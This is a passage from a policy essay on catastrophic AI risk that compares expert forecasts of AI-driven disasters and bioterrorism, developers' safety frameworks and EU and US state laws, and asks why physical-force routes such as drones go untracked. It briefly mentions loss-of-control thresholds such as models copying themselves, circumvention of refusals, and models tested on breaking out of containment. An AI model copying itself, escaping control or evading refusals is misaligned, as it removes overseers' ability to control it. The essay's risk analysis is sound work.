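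The researchers raised the survey's financial threshold from $10 billion after a pilot test because some of the risks already cause more than that in losses in a year. This suggests that accumulated losses could count, not only a single disaster. The thresholds for different kinds of harm are also uneven. On MIT FutureTech's published scale, the collapse of a country's infrastructure is only "severe", one level below catastrophic, unless the deaths or other losses are large enough to qualify.

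The experts may have been unusually worried, because they rated only risks in which they said they had expertise, and people who specialise in a danger tend to take it seriously. This also meant that between 34 and 163 people rated each risk. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their panel had no particular record of accurate prediction, and note that other forecasts of AI catastrophe by 2030 range from 0.01% to 0.35%, though those forecasts set the threshold at 800 million deaths. The drop from 21% to 12% is also hard to interpret, because the survey did not specify the mitigations and each expert had to imagine them.

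The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey comes closer to ranking the routes. When its forecasters explained how an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage might happen, they most often mentioned errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, and cyberattacks. Military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and the deliberate use of AI as a weapon. The ranking reflects how often forecasters mentioned each cause, not how likely they thought it was. Even so, errors are notably near the top, whereas developers' safety policies cover weapons much more than errors.

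The 62% is less alarming than it looks, because fifty deaths is a low threshold and 2050 is a long way off. The experts thought that if such an event happened at all, there was an even chance of it happening by 2035, which implies a chance of about 31% by then. This survey and the one by Saeri and colleagues both set the threshold for cyber losses at $100 billion, but this one sets the threshold for deaths at fifty and theirs sets it at a million.

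*What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* describes an older tournament, held in 2022, that did separate biology from AI. Its 169 forecasters thought biology less likely than either AI or nuclear weapons to cause a global catastrophe. AI leaders now tell Axios that they worry most about a pathogen. These views are compatible, since the leaders were naming the worst thing AI might do and the forecasters were comparing biology with everything AI might do. Most of the forecasters also answered before modern chatbots existed.

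### The odds of an epidemic

In the survey on epidemics, the median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028 at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if an AI could match the best team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most participants did not expect this until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had matched the top team by April 2025, according to the institute, which worked with SecureBio on the comparison.

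The institute also asked what would happen if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a known virus. The median expert's estimate rose to 1.25%. It fell back to 0.4% if AI companies protected their models against tricks that get around refusals and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. But the scenario with the largest fall in risk also assumed that frontier models would be proprietary, and open-weight models with similar abilities could undo much of the benefit.

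Applying the experts' own reasoning after o3's result would now put the risk at about 1.5%. But when Parry and colleagues surveyed a different group later in 2025, the median estimate was still 0.3%, even though their definition also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. Perhaps forecasters worry less about a test an AI has passed than about one they have to imagine. They may also have expected safeguards to offset much of the danger.

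After learning that LLMs had barely helped novices in the laboratory trial, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2%. The group said its estimate would rise to 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found that 25% of novices with LLMs succeeded, compared with 5% of those without.

These low estimates are very uncertain. In the first round, the middle half of the answers to Parry and colleagues ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold difference. Their definition included laboratory accidents, so the 1977 pandemic would count if an accident caused it. One such event in about fifty years would suggest a risk nearer 2% a year than 0.3%. A single disputed case is weak evidence, and laboratory safety has changed since then, but the case is a reason not to treat 0.3% as an upper limit.

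*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* makes a separate estimate for attacks by one person. It assumes that AI enables an extra 10% of people with science and engineering degrees to make a fairly complex virus, and also helps them plan an attack. Under those assumptions, the yearly chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, which adds an expected 12,000 deaths a year. Dividing the deaths by the increase in probability gives about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. Almost all the expected harm comes from a very rare event, so a safeguard could save thousands of lives a year on average without any visible benefit for decades.

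### What developers and lawmakers single out

Developers' safety policies concentrate on biology, hacking and loss of control. METR found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind set thresholds for their models' abilities, such as helping to develop biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, copying themselves and automating AI research. It later compared the policies of twelve companies, including Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, and found that the newer policies had the same basic components (METR, 2025).

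OpenAI's 2025 framework closely tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. It puts nuclear and radiological weapons in a lower tier for further research. The framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is far above the threshold in California's law.

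Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company started to change this framework after its Astra model came near the Critical cyber level, and that new monitoring adds about 20% to computing costs.

Under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, developers of the most capable models must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet both this code and California's law, uses the same four. OpenAI says that its approach to manipulation is still exploratory. It also says that it cannot fully study nuclear weapons outside a classified setting, and that the need for fissile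 material and specialised equipment is a major physical barrier to building them.

The definition of catastrophic risk in California's and New York's laws leaves out expert-level help with conventional weapons, and it counts cyberattacks and violent crimes only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. The harm could therefore fall outside the definition if a person closely directed an AI in a large cyberattack or used one to pilot armed drones. California's law also exempts lawful activity by the federal government, which includes much military use of AI.

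These documents therefore classify attacks on power and water as cyberattacks, and violence mainly as a form of lost control. They have no separate category for faulty automatic control, armed drones or hijacked robots. This might be because general models add little to these risks, because other regulators are responsible for them, or because the drafters overlooked them.

### Is there a good reason to leave out physical force?

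OpenAI has published the test it uses to decide which risks to track. A risk must have a plausible path to harm, the harm must be severe, and developers must be able to measure the relevant ability. The risk must also be *net new*, meaning that nobody could have caused the harm at the same scale and cost with the tools of 2021, and the harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy.

A mass drone attack arguably meets all of these conditions except being net new. It could kill thousands of people immediately, and researchers can measure how well a model flies a drone. But commercial drones could already follow a person in 2021, and the software that lets them do so has little to do with frontier models. A fault in a plant's controller is even more clearly not net new, since engineers have been making such faults for decades.

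An AI company can sensibly decide which of its own models to hold back by asking how much each would add to an attack, since withholding a model that adds nothing would not prevent harm. Current evidence mostly indicates that general models add little to physical attacks. In the experiments by Berman and colleagues, language models usually failed when they controlled robots directly. That evidence is becoming less conclusive, however, because Claude models have written software for a small drone and helped beginners to program a robot dog. The uplift may come from models writing the control software rather than controlling the robot themselves. There is still no trial of physical uplift comparable to the biology trial with 153 novices.

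The net-new condition does not measure total danger, because it excludes harms that were already possible, however large. A route's absence from a company's framework is therefore no evidence that the route is safe.

The argument about other regulators is partly right. Aviation authorities certify aircraft, inspectors visit chemical plants, and road safety agencies can order recalls. They know much more about brakes and relief valves than an AI company does. But certification can miss dangerous flaws, as the FAA's did with the 737 MAX. Most of these agencies also approve a particular machine for a particular purpose, so they are less well suited to a general model that can operate many kinds of machine and may change with the next update. The gap is larger for military drones, because the EU's AI Act excludes systems built solely for military use and governments have not agreed on a treaty.

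Simple oversight is the least convincing explanation, because the drafters clearly knew that software can move machines. OpenAI considered physical barriers when it wrote about nuclear weapons, and an explanatory passage in the AI Act mentions the capacity of models to control physical systems and interfere with critical infrastructure. But companies borrow from each other. OpenAI acknowledges that Meta's framework influenced its five conditions, so an early decision about what to include could spread through the industry with little further thought.

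Adding a capability threshold for physical force would probably achieve little. The controllers and drone programs that can already do harm would fall below any threshold designed for frontier models, and a higher score on a robotics test would not show whether a model controlled a toy or a refinery. Asking what a system can operate and who could stop it would be more useful.

OpenAI has moved some way towards this for its own systems. It says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it judges at each stage whether its protections are sufficient for a model's abilities and access. It now trains frontier models without live internet access, and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. Developers could apply the same test to their customers' uses by requiring customers to declare when a model will control dangerous machinery, much as DNA suppliers check who is buying.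 This would not cover open-weight models or ordinary industrial software, so responsibility for those would have to stay with the people who own and inspect the equipment.
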